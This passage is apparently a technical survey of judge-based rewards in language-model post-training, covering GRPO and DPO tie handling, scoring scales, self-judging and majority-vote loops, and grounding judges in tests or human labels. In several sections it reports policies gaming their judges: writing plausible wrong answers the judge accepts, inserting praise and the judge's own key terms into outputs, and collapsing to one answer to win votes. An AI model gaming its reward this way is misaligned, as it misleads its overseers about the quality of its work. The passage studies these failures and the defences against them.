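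*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without the division. This was a single diagnostic comparison, and reward is a poor measure of success when it may no longer track quality.

Dividing by σ matters less when scores are only 0 or 1. In a group of eight with both scores, σ lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of groups by a factor of 1.5 at most. Removing it still makes the updates smaller, so the learning rate may need retuning. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates a reduction of nearly threefold for a group of eight with one differing answer, and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128.

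Removing the division also gives little protection once the whole batch is nearly uniform. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, scales each step by the recent size of the gradients. If every group's advantages shrink together, Adam gradually enlarges the steps again. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch has the same weakness. Both changes protect informative groups from uninformative ones, so they help only when the batch contains some informative groups.

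Many runs combine the judge's score with another reward, such as whether code passes its tests. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when the judge gives every response in a group the same score, the other reward alone determines their ranking. Training continues, and may even go well, without the judge affecting it.

### Ties and near-ties in DPO

DPO uses the judge's scores only to decide which answer is preferred. For one pair, the gradient of its loss is

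−β × (1 − s) × (∇ log p(preferred) − ∇ log p(rejected))

where p is the probability the policy gives an answer, β is the strength parameter, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as training separates the two answers. At the start of training, s is 0.5. The scores appear nowhere, so a pair scored 5 and 4.9 gets the same weight as a pair scored 5 and 1, just as in GRPO with division. Weighting each pair by its score difference would play the same role as leaving out the division.

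If all the answers tie, the update depends on how the code handles ties. Yuan and colleagues discarded tied pairs. A program that takes the first answer with the highest score and the first with the lowest score selects the same answer as both preferred and rejected, so the two gradients cancel. A program that breaks ties at random trains at full strength on an arbitrary preference.

Discarding ties does not solve the problem, because the remaining score differences may be due to chance. Suppose a judge gives a 5 with probability 0.95 and a 4 otherwise, regardless of the answer. With four answers per prompt, all four scores tie on about 81% of prompts, which are dropped. The training set then consists entirely of random preferences from the other 19%.

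#### Answers that grow alike

A DPO update also shrinks as the preferred and rejected answers become more alike, which happened in the self-rewarding loop whose score gap fell ninefold. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang et al.), which reported that run, proves that the size of the difference between the gradients for the two answers is at most C × ‖h₁ − h₂‖, where h₁ and h₂ are the model's internal representations of the answers and C is a constant that depends on the pair.

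The theorem requires that the gradient change smoothly with the representation and that C not grow as the answers converge. The theorem fits paraphrases better than answers that differ in one decisive word. If two solutions are identical up to the final number, the gradients of the shared text cancel exactly, but the final number can still produce a useful update.

Their remedy draws the two halves of each pair from different versions of the model. Each round works as follows.

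1. The current model and the original model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the preferred one. The lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. The pair counts only if the preferred answer has the higher score.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores the best of them above the preferred answer, it takes that answer's place.
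4. DPO on the upgraded pairs, starting again from the current model, produces the model for the next round.

Two such rounds take about as much computation as four ordinary ones. They raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 29.44%, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding. Four rounds using only the past answers reached 29.06%, so the rejected answers account for nearly all of the gain. The advantage was much smaller for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, at 33.66% against 32.91%.

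The method keeps the answers distinct, but the current model still judges all of them. If it gives every answer a 5, no pair passes the test in step 2 and training stops. Using a separate 13-billion-parameter judge instead improved both the ordinary loop and the temporal one, which suggests that the quality of the judging was still limiting both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot work if ordinary self-rewarding brings no improvement.

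### Coarse and fine scales

One way to avoid ties is to use a finer scale. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true-or-false verdicts on each rubric criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. They measured the tie rate, the share of answer pairs within a group that get the same total reward. A group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0 has 15 tied pairs out of 28, or 54%, but still produces an update.

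Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and in seven they reduced the share of groups in which every score was the same. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, but with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B they did so in only three. The final grader came from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, so it may have favoured policies trained with that judge.

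The finer scale made GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts more repeatable but not more accurate, since they agreed less often with those of a panel of stronger models. The finer scale probably helped because more groups produced an update, and enough of the extra score differences reflected real differences in quality.

*CoRPO* (2025) found the opposite. Replacing a scale of 0 to 10 with four values (−2, −1, 1 and 2) raised the average score on familiar tasks from 0.37 to 0.56. The paper attributes the gain to removing small amounts of partial credit, which had weakened the learning signal. A coarse scale discards small differences, real or not, which helps if most of them are noise. GRPO enlarges the differences that a fine scale keeps, including any noise. The fractional scores in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* carry the same risk.

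### One judgment or several

Averaging several judgments of the same answer breaks ties and reduces random noise. With 16 independent judgments, the noise falls to a quarter. This helps if the answers differ in quality. If they are equally good, GRPO divides by the smaller spread in their scores, which restores the remaining noise to full size.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an extreme case from training a recommender, where the reward for an item was the share of responders who named it. If a group has only one hit, that item gets the same advantage whether one of 40 responders named it or all 40 did. One run with these averaged rewards diverged after about 850 steps. The paper treats the divergence as a worst case, since a run on another model with length controls trained normally.

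Averaging different judges can reduce their biases, but it brings in the weaker judge's mistakes. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model to answer medical questions. It scored 0.296 with one judge, 0.338 with another and 0.307 with their average. The score rose to 0.347 when the team set the advantage to zero for the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges strongly disagreed.

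A separate test of the cutoff makes that gain less certain. Removing no answers gave 0.314, removing 2% gave 0.273 and removing 5% gave 0.330. It is hard to see why removing 2% would lower the result so much, so differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. Filtering by disagreement also does nothing when both judges give every answer a 5.

### The most likely score or the mean

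A judge's written score doesn't show how sure the judge was. Before the model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible one. Suppose it gives both answer A and answer B a 5 with probability 0.6, but the remaining 0.4 is on a 4 for A and a 1 for B. The most likely score is 5 for both, but the mean is 4.6 for A and 3.4 for B.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much information is lost in such ties. They used pairs with a known better answer, scored from 1 to 9. The judge's most likely scores for the two answers tied 17% of the time for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. On those tied pairs, the mean of the judge's score distribution picked the better answer 72% and 69% of the time, respectively. A 99-point scale did not reliably reduce ties, which rose to 20% for GPT-4o and fell to 24% for Llama.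 Answers from one policy late in training probably differ less than these pairs, so the mean may pick the better one less often.

Asking the judge to reason first can remove this advantage. The reasoning commits the model to one line of argument, and its probabilities then bunch around one score. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the score distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale of 0 to 1. Llama's accuracy with the mean fell from 79.3% without reasoning to 72.7% with it. Averaging over several lines of reasoning might recover some of the spread, but the team did not test this.

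Liu and colleagues obtained 0.364 when they trained with mean scores from two judges and 0.295 with whole-number scores from the same judges. They removed strong disagreements in both cases. The version with means also gave more weight to the more confident judge, so the gain may not be due to the means alone.

### Absolute scores or comparisons

Judges that give every answer a high score may still be able to choose between two answers. *Before the Action* (2026) tests models on proposing hypotheses. In scientific fields, 95% to 98% of absolute scores were 4 or higher out of 5, but direct comparisons still separated the models clearly. The two methods agreed only roughly on how to rank the models, and the clearer separation does not show which ranking was right.

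*ArenaRL* turns comparisons into rewards by holding a tournament within each group of answers. The judge seeds the answers by comparing each one with a reference answer, then compares them with each other in knockout rounds, and the final ranks replace the scores. A tournament of eight answers takes 14 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28. Agents trained with the two methods did almost equally well, with average win rates of 32.5% and 32.9% respectively. In the main experiment, the tournament raised the travel-planning win rate to 41.8%. However, its judge was also given the agents' reasoning and tool use, while the judge in the GRPO run was given only final answers, so the gain cannot be attributed to the comparison format alone.

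Weaker judges may do worse when comparing two answers than when scoring each one separately. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.3% with separate scores but at best 74.2% when naming the better answer. GPT-4o did better with comparisons, reaching 90.5%, compared with 88.0% for separate scores.

### When the judge is blind

Using a finer scale, averaging several judgments, or taking the mean of the judge's score distribution can recover a preference that a single written score doesn't show, but can't create a preference the judge lacks. If the judge gives right and wrong answers the same probability distribution over scores, their mean scores are equal, and so are their expected averages over any number of judgments.

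Comparing two answers is a different task from scoring one, so it may work where absolute scoring has failed. This is easy to check by showing the judge pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, in both orders. If the judge picks the correct answer only half the time, it cannot tell correct from wrong answers by comparison either.

When the judge can't tell responses apart, forcing it to rank them is worse than allowing a tie. Eight identical scores produce no update, but eight ranks always produce advantages from 1.53 down to −1.53. If the ranking is random, the updates push the policy in no consistent direction. If it follows length or a confident tone, they push the policy towards that feature in every group.

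## What the policy learns when the judge cannot check answers

A loop can collapse even if the judge's weights never change, because training changes the answers that the judge sees. Without a reference solution or a test to run, a judge can assess only how plausible an answer looks, so it accepts some wrong answers. Training on its verdicts makes every kind of accepted answer more common. If correct answers are hard to produce, the policy can raise its acceptance rate more easily by writing wrong answers that the judge accepts.

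### Learning to write acceptable wrong answers

Zhou observed this in the loop described earlier, where a Qwen3-4B model's acceptance rate for its own answers rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while its accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. Each run had two training rounds of 128 GSM8K questions each. The model wrote four answers to each question, each containing only a final answer and a trace of its working, and accepted those it scored at least 0.5 out of 1. Each DPO pair set an accepted answer against a rejected one to the same question. The figures after training are averages over three random seeds on all 1,319 test questions.

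The judge's starting error rates explain why this taught the policy so little mathematics. It accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Since only 21% of answers were correct, about 72% of the accepted answers were wrong, as were about 97% of the rejected ones. If these shares applied independently to the accepted and rejected answers in each pair, both answers were wrong in about 70% of pairs. Such pairs teach the policy only which wrong answers the judge accepts.

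Larger models learned the same thing. When Zhou repeated the test with the judge from before training, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The accepted wrong answers from later rounds were shorter on average than those from earlier rounds, so the policy had not simply padded its answers. They were tidily structured but contained faulty arithmetic.

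A control run used the same data and algorithm but based the reward on whether answers were correct instead of on the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the judge-truth gap moved by less than 0.01, so the inflation came from the judge's reward and not from DPO.

### Calculating the judge-truth gap

The gap depends on three quantities. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The acceptance rate adds up the correct and the wrong answers that pass:

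acceptance = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting the accuracy a leaves

gap = (1 − a)f − am

In Zhou's starting figures, the fraction of answers that were correct (a) was 0.209, and the judge accepted 0.651 of the wrong answers (f). Discrimination was 0.313, so the judge accepted 0.651 + 0.313 = 0.964 of the correct answers and rejected the other 0.036 (m). The formula gives a gap between acceptance and accuracy of 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches the measured gap of 0.716 − 0.209.

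In the most conservative of the three runs, f rose to 0.906 and discrimination fell to 0.059. Their sum, 0.965, is the share of correct answers the judge accepted, and it had not changed. All of the lost discrimination therefore came from the judge accepting more wrong answers.

The acceptance rate f cannot exceed 1, so the formula also gives the limit mentioned earlier, the policy's error rate of 1 − a. This limit holds for any judge, so it can't be falsified, although Zhou says it can. It is more useful to ask how close a loop comes to the limit.

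| Policy | Starting accuracy | 1 − accuracy | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning suppressed | 0.180 | 0.820 | 0.635 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning suppressed | 0.422 | 0.578 | 0.531 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

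For three of the four policies with suppressed reasoning, the gap came within about 0.06 of the bound. The accurate policies had little room for a gap, and their gaps reached at most about half of the bound. A hard benchmark does not by itself create a large gap. On the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B with normal reasoning had an accuracy of 0.637 and a gap of only 0.086 before training.

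The upper bound on the gap depends on the policy's current accuracy, so a bound calculated from the starting accuracy holds for a whole run only if training does not make the policy worse. Zhou's policies kept their accuracy, but in Wang's run with a fixed 1.5-billion-parameter judge, accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The gap in that run ended at 0.91, well above the bound of 0.67 calculated from the starting accuracy.

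Zhou also proposes a risk score, calculated before training by multiplying the starting f by 1 − a. It ranks the broad settings well, but not the four model sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest score, 0.30, yet its gap was larger than that of the 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.35. The 8-billion-parameter model's judge was strict at first, but the policy learned to produce wrong answers that it accepted. When Llama-3.1-8B was both policy and judge, the judge initially accepted only 13% of wrong answers, and the inflation was weaker. A strict judge may slow inflation, but these results do not show that strictness reliably prevents it.

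### Adding more judges

A policy that has learned one judge's quirks should do worse with other judges. Zhou tested this by showing the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to judges that were not used in training. The table shows results from the most conservative run, before and after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65% → 91% | 0.313 → 0.059 |
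| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.377 → 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.270 → 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.207 → 0.051 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% → 55% | 0.311 → 0.086 |

Every judge lost most of its ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and requiring unanimity did not prevent this. By the end, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers, averaged over the three runs.

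The three judges shared weaknesses before training. All three accepted the same wrong answer 44% of the time, compared with the 24% expected if their errors had been independent. Training then produced more answers of the kind that all three accept. Of 255 wrong answers that all three accepted only after training, 117 were to questions where none of them had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

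More convincing mistakes explain only part of Llama's lost discrimination. Slightly more than half of the loss came from a drop in the share of correct answers it accepted, from 75% to 65%.

Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, with no gain in accuracy. The share accepted by a separate Qwen3-14B judge, which had no role in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

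Zhou gives a theoretical reason. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, then so is any panel whose rule never counts an extra acceptance against an answer, whether it requires one vote, a majority or unanimity. A policy that makes its mistakes look more plausible can therefore get past all of these rules at once. The proof assumes that one shared sense of plausibility drives all the judges. Their verdicts on wrong answers have correlations of 0.29 to 0.38, which suggests that this is only partly true, and judges with different blind spots could do better. The judging procedure also matters, since the same Qwen3-4B judge rejected nearly all of these wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first.

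A panel of judges was more useful on code. Before any training, all three judges accepted 16% of a small model's wrong programs, while the strictest judge alone accepted 26%. The panel's rate was still 2.4 times what it would have been if the judges' errors were independent.

The code experiments also show that a gap can grow without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems, and the same model judged them. The gap was 0.20 for a program picked at random and 0.588 for the one the judge rated highest, yet the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Suppressed reasoning cannot explain this result because the model was free to reason, so a low success rate was enough to produce it.

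### Runs that did not inflate

Whether the judge becomes more lenient can depend on the random seed. Zhou ran the self-judging loop with five seeds, using Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. Every run began with an acceptance rate of about 65% and an accuracy of 24% on 256 test questions. In three runs, the acceptance rate rose to between 81% and 86%, and the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, the acceptance rate ended at 60% and 64%. Accuracy hardly changed in any run.

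One clean run is therefore weak evidence that a recipe is safe. If three runs in five inflate, two clean runs in a row will happen 16% of the time. Five runs are also too few to estimate the rate well.

The inflated Gemma runs also produced longer answers, and between 40% and 44% of the answers hit the length limit, compared with 14% at the start. With Qwen, the accepted wrong answers had become shorter, so answers can get either longer or shorter when this problem occurs.

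### When self-judging has worked

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (later retitled *RLSR*), Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) report real gains from training a model on its own judgments of its answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge and no reference solutions. On one task, a puzzle called Countdown in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, performance rose by about 20% with the best of four judge prompts, roughly as much as with a rule-based checker.

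The team also trained the model on integrals. On a simple set with known solutions, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose gradually during training, but the policy still improved. In a further loop, the model also wrote its own practice problems. Its score on the 20-question qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition, rose by 8 percentage points to 43%, a gain of fewer than two questions, and then levelled off.

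A larger improvement came from using GPT-4o to judge a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs. The policy's score rose from 50% to 67%, though GPT-4o itself scored only 42%. A policy can evidently learn to outperform its judge, at least where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

Simonds and colleagues' experiments probably differed from Zhou's mainly in how easily the judge could check answers. Checking a Countdown answer takes a few lines of arithmetic, and differentiating a proposed integral is far more routine than finding it. To check the answer to a word problem, a judge has to redo much of the solution. Simonds and colleagues also gave the judge only the text inside the answer tags, without the working, whereas Zhou's judge received a trace. The policy in Simonds and colleagues' experiments could reason at length, and its accuracy on the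 simple integrals began at about 54% once the team allowed for formatting errors. Their judge was frozen, but this probably mattered less, because frozen judges also accepted wrong answers from Zhou's policies. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

Countdown answers are easy to check, but the policy still found wrong answers that the judge accepted with the other three prompts, and the judge's scores drifted away from the true ones. The team developed the successful prompt by comparing the judge's verdicts with the formal checker's. Without the checker, it would have been hard to tell which of the four prompts to trust. GPT-4o was less sensitive to the wording, which suggests that stronger judges need less prompt tuning.

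Results are worse when answers are hard to check. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own verdicts about competition problems, and its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 25.7% to 13.4%.

### Praise in the policy's own output

A policy can raise its score with plausible mistakes or with text that influences the judge directly. The policy in *Qwen-AgentWorld* learned to raise its scores by repeating key terms from the judge's instructions, as well as by adding the claims of success mentioned earlier to its predictions.

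The developers took three measures against this.

- For some of the data, a program checks the prediction and gives it 0 or full marks. The judge's score and this check count in a ratio of nine to one.
- The judge's instructions sort content by type. Content with only one right value has to match exactly, so praise in that part of a prediction earns nothing.
- A strict parser passes only the marked prediction to the judge, which never sees the policy's reasoning.

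The first measure may not be enough to deter praise. The judge marks five qualities from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and the program awards 0 or 25. If the nine-to-one weighting applies within each prediction, failing the program's check lowers the score by 2.5 points. Raising the judge's mark by one on every quality adds 4.5, so praise that persuades the judge could more than offset the loss. The other two measures limit how much praise can add to the score or where the judge can encounter it.

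The team also tried a reward based on whether a judge found that a prediction could plausibly have come from a real environment. Training barely made progress, mainly because the judge rejected too many accurate predictions. A plausibility judge can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient.

Scores also lost their spread when the team split each recorded interaction into several training examples. Examples from the same interaction shared long opening passages, and training collapsed quickly. Using one example per interaction fixed this.

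### Agreement as the judge

Some training loops have no separate judge and instead score the policy's answers by a vote among them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each problem, treated the most common final answer as correct, and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched it. Because the policy writes the answers being counted, the vote changes as the policy changes.

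The method works well at first because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. On two of the three training sets, the best held-out accuracy was about as high as with true labels. On the third, DAPO (17,398 competition problems), accuracy also rose quickly. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy eventually reached with true labels, and then fell sharply.

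The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, and the model moved abruptly away from its starting distribution. It had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the problem. A constant answer gets all 32 votes, so it earns the highest possible reward. The scores in each group are then all equal, so there is no difference between them that could move the policy back. A year later, *Co-RL* reported that long training with TTRL, which uses the same voting rule, also ended in collapse.

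Training did not collapse when Shafayat and colleagues used only the 30 problems from a single competition. The policy settled on one answer per problem, and the unanimous votes then provided no further training signal. The team suspects that a large set keeps supplying problems on which the votes are still split, so training continues until giving the same answer to every problem becomes the easiest way for the policy to agree with itself.

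They found three ways to avoid the collapse.

- Stop training when accuracy on a small labelled set peaks. Holding out 1% of DAPO was enough, since accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set.
- Take the majority answers from the original model once and keep them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy, so updating the labels had brought little benefit.
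- Train only on the easiest third of the problems. Choosing them by how strongly the model's answers agreed requires no true labels, and performance held up over three passes through the data.

The last result has two possible explanations, because the easiest third is also a much smaller set.

### Confident mistakes

A vote does the most damage where the policy is confident and wrong. Suppose 10 of 16 answers agree on a wrong result, 4 are correct, and the other 2 are wrong in different ways. The vote rewards the 10 wrong answers and gives the 4 correct ones nothing, so 14 of the 16 rewards are mistaken. Training then makes the policy more likely to give the same wrong answer, as happened with TTRL. Yuan, Wang and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop.

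They measure it in three ways. The first is the average difference between the reward used and the reward a true label would give, which is 14/16, or 0.875, in the example. The second compares the reward used with the reward the policy's own answers would produce, to show how closely the reward follows the policy. The third shows whether the errors more often reward wrong answers or withhold reward from right ones, after adjusting for the number of right and wrong answers.

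To separate these effects, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted labels. Higher levels of error lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same overall level of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding reward from right ones. Withholding reward mostly weakens a correct update, while rewarding a wrong answer pushes the policy towards a mistake. Rewards that closely followed the policy's own answers helped when the majority of those answers was right and hurt when it was wrong. A lenient judge tends to reward wrong answers, which helps explain why a model's own verdicts did so badly on competition problems.

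A softer rule gives each answer a reward equal to its share of the vote. In the example, this lowers the average error from 0.875 to 0.59. But if the 10 matching answers are correct, the softer rule has an error of 0.30 and the ordinary vote has none. In the published results, all for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DAPO, the softer rule did worse overall.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
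|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| True labels | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| The model's own verdicts | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Share of the vote | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Two policies voting together | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Majority voting raised average accuracy but reduced the share of problems that the model could solve within eight attempts. The model became more consistent but stopped finding some correct solutions that it used to find occasionally, a loss that average accuracy alone does not show.

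The best label-free result came from training two policies on different parts of the data and pooling their answers in one vote. When agreement was weak, the method gave the soft reward more weight and drew fewer training examples from the leading answer. It merged the two policies at the end. Removing the second policy hurt results more than removing any other part. This is consistent with the failure of Zhou's panel, because his three judges all rated an existing answer, so one convincing answer could mislead them all. Here, each policy produced its own answers before the vote, so one policy's mistake could not influence the other's answer, though both can still make the same mistake independently.

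### Why many problems end in one answer

Strengthening the majority answer on each problem separately would leave different problems with different answers, so it does not explain why a model ends up giving one answer to everything. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that the problems influence each other through the model's shared parameters. It starts from a finding by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) that this kind of training stayed stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

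Ding's model gives each of N problems two possible answers, A and B. The log-odds of answering A to problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all of them, and λ sets how strongly the problems respond to v. In a language model, v could be a preference for a certain number or format. If the policy samples three answers per problem, voting pushes zᵢ by an average of

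F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of answering A. The push is positive when A is more likely and negative when B is, so each problem moves towards its current favourite.

Suppose half the problems start with log-odds of 0.5 and half with −0.5, so their pushes on v cancel. If chance then raises every problem's log-odds by 0.1, the problems where A is favoured move to 0.6 and push v up with a force of 0.067, while those where B is favoured move to −0.4 and push it down with a force of 0.047. The net push raises v further, and the imbalance grows. If the problems start at 2 and −2 instead, the same shift gives an upward force of 0.076 and a downward force of 0.084, and the imbalance shrinks. The effect reverses at log-odds of about ±1.32, so a problem contributes to the instability only while p is between 0.21 and 0.79.

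The outcome depends on whether the problems become confident before the shared bias takes over. Each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v collects the signal from all of them. Adding problems therefore gives the shared bias more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, collapse set in when

λ² × N × ln(F_max / F_start)

exceeded about 2.6, where F_max is the strongest possible push, about 0.096, and F_start is the push at the beginning. With λ = 0.1 and starting log-odds of 0.5, F_start is 0.058 and the formula puts the threshold at about 500 problems. The simulations gave 536. Doubling λ cuts the threshold to about a quarter. Above it, the reward went to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance for two answers.

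This fits what Shafayat and colleagues found, where training stayed stable on a 30-problem set but collapsed on DAPO. It also suggests that training on their easiest third could have helped both because it had fewer problems and because the answers were more confident. The threshold applies to voting, though, and does not protect against a lenient judge. Zhou's policies used only 128 questions per round and still learned to write mistakes the judge would accept.

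Ding also trained a small Transformer to decide whether three digits add up to more than three others. Its answers collapsed more often when there were more problems and when the starting model was less confident. Building the network so that no parameter could push all answers the same way prevented collapse in every run, and adding such a parameter back caused collapse again. These results are good evidence for the proposed cause in that network.

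Predicting collapse before training was harder. Measurements of the untrained network ranked runs well by risk but usually underestimated that risk. One network, predicted to be safe because its starting answers were confident, collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test the theory on a pretrained language model, which has many more shared tendencies, all of which change during training. The critical number of problems from the simple model therefore can't be used to choose a safe size for a real training set.

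Ding also added a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch, similar to the exploration bonuses used to keep a policy's outputs varied. This prevented collapse and preserved accuracy in the simple model. In the Transformer, it kept the answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned an arbitrary rule that happened to divide the problems evenly.

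## Tying the judge to evidence outside the loop

Lenient judges and unanimous votes both fail because the policy can change the evidence used to score it. Grounding the judge in evidence from outside the training loop can prevent this. The table lists the main sources of such evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Cost | Where it applies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers or tests | Collecting solved problems or writing tests | Mathematics, code, short factual questions | The checker misreads an answer, or the question has no single answer |
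| Human labels | Expert time, and more of it as the policy changes | Proofs, preferences between answers | The labels cover too few answers or only the final score |
| Correctness as a filter on criteria or tasks | Known answers or a program to run, plus extra sampling | Reasoning problems, tasks with executable programs | Useless criteria pass by chance, or bad tasks leak in |
| The judge's own answer | A full solution to every question | Problems the judge can solve, with a short final answer | Judge and policy make the same mistake |

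The judge's own answer is a borderline case. It comes from inside the loop, and it helps only as long as it does not depend on the answer under review.

### Exact answers and tests

Labelling takes little work when the correct answers are known, but a program still has to recognise a correct answer in whatever form the policy writes it. Hong and colleagues tested a rule-based checker on 1,098 mathematics answers, half of them correct. It accepted 3% of the wrong answers but only 63% of the correct ones, because it could not read many unusual formats. A 4-billion-parameter language model accepted 99% of the correct answers, but also 11% of the wrong ones.

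*Cooper* therefore uses the checker to choose the judge's training pairs and the judge to score the policy. An assistant model writes the corrupted answer in each pair and tries again if the checker does not reject it. The judge does worse on its training objective when it gives both answers the same score than when it tells them apart, so training discourages constant scores.

The judge in *Cooper* is also given the reference answer whenever it scores. It was 89% accurate on a mathematics test where guessing gives about 50%, while five reward models without a reference answer were between 47% and 53% accurate. In this case the reference answer alone did not prevent exploitation, because the policy exploited a frozen judge that had one. When the judge kept training on checked pairs, its accuracy held at about 89.7% and the policy's average reward stayed near 0.5. The comparison with a frozen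 judge does not show what would happen if the judge kept training without those pairs.

*RL Tango* (2025) uses known answers to compute the judge's reward but does not show them to the judge. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads a question and a solution, then gives a verdict on each step and on the whole solution. It is rewarded when its overall verdict agrees with the known answer. The policy gets its main reward for a correct final answer. The judge's step verdicts add a smaller reward, whose weight under GRPO starts at 10% and decays to 0.1%, so a bad judge can do little damage late in training.

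Even with correct labels, the judge collapsed at first because most of the policy's early solutions were wrong, and it quickly learned to call everything incorrect. If 90% of solutions are wrong, that verdict earns 90% of the available points. The remedy divides the judge's update for each solution by the square root of the number of solutions with the same label. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 correct ones, each correct solution then counts three times as much as a wrong one, so the wrong solutions together have three times the weight of the correct ones instead of nine times.

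The same calculation applies in reverse to a strong policy. If 90% of its solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything earns 90% of the points, even though every label is right. Labels therefore need balancing throughout a run, especially as the policy improves.

With the trained judge, the policy averaged 46.1% on five competition benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with known answers alone. In a smaller experiment on a letter puzzle, the policy made no progress for 20 steps when the judge was frozen, and it finished below a policy trained without a judge. As with *Cooper*, the ablation freezes the judge but keeps the labels, so it cannot show how the judge would perform without them.

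### Human labels

A proof has no final answer to match, and a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore had mathematicians score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge writes an analysis of each proof and predicts its score. Its reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's.

A judge can still earn full reward if it correctly gives a flawed proof 0 but invents the flaws. To prevent this, the experts also graded the judge's analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier on those grades. The judge's score reward is now multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing a flaw lowers the reward even when the score is right. The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier assigned these grades, so part of the rise may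 reflect analyses tailored to the meta-verifier rather than sounder ones. However, it was trained on human grades, unlike the meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*.

The policy also has to assess its own proofs. The proof counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. If a proof deserves 0, the policy receives 0.24 for scoring it 0 with a sound analysis, and nothing for giving it full marks. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

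Expert labelling gets slower as proofs get harder, so the team gradually automated it.

1. The judge writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, several meta-verifications vote on whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this vote, that score becomes the label. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded.

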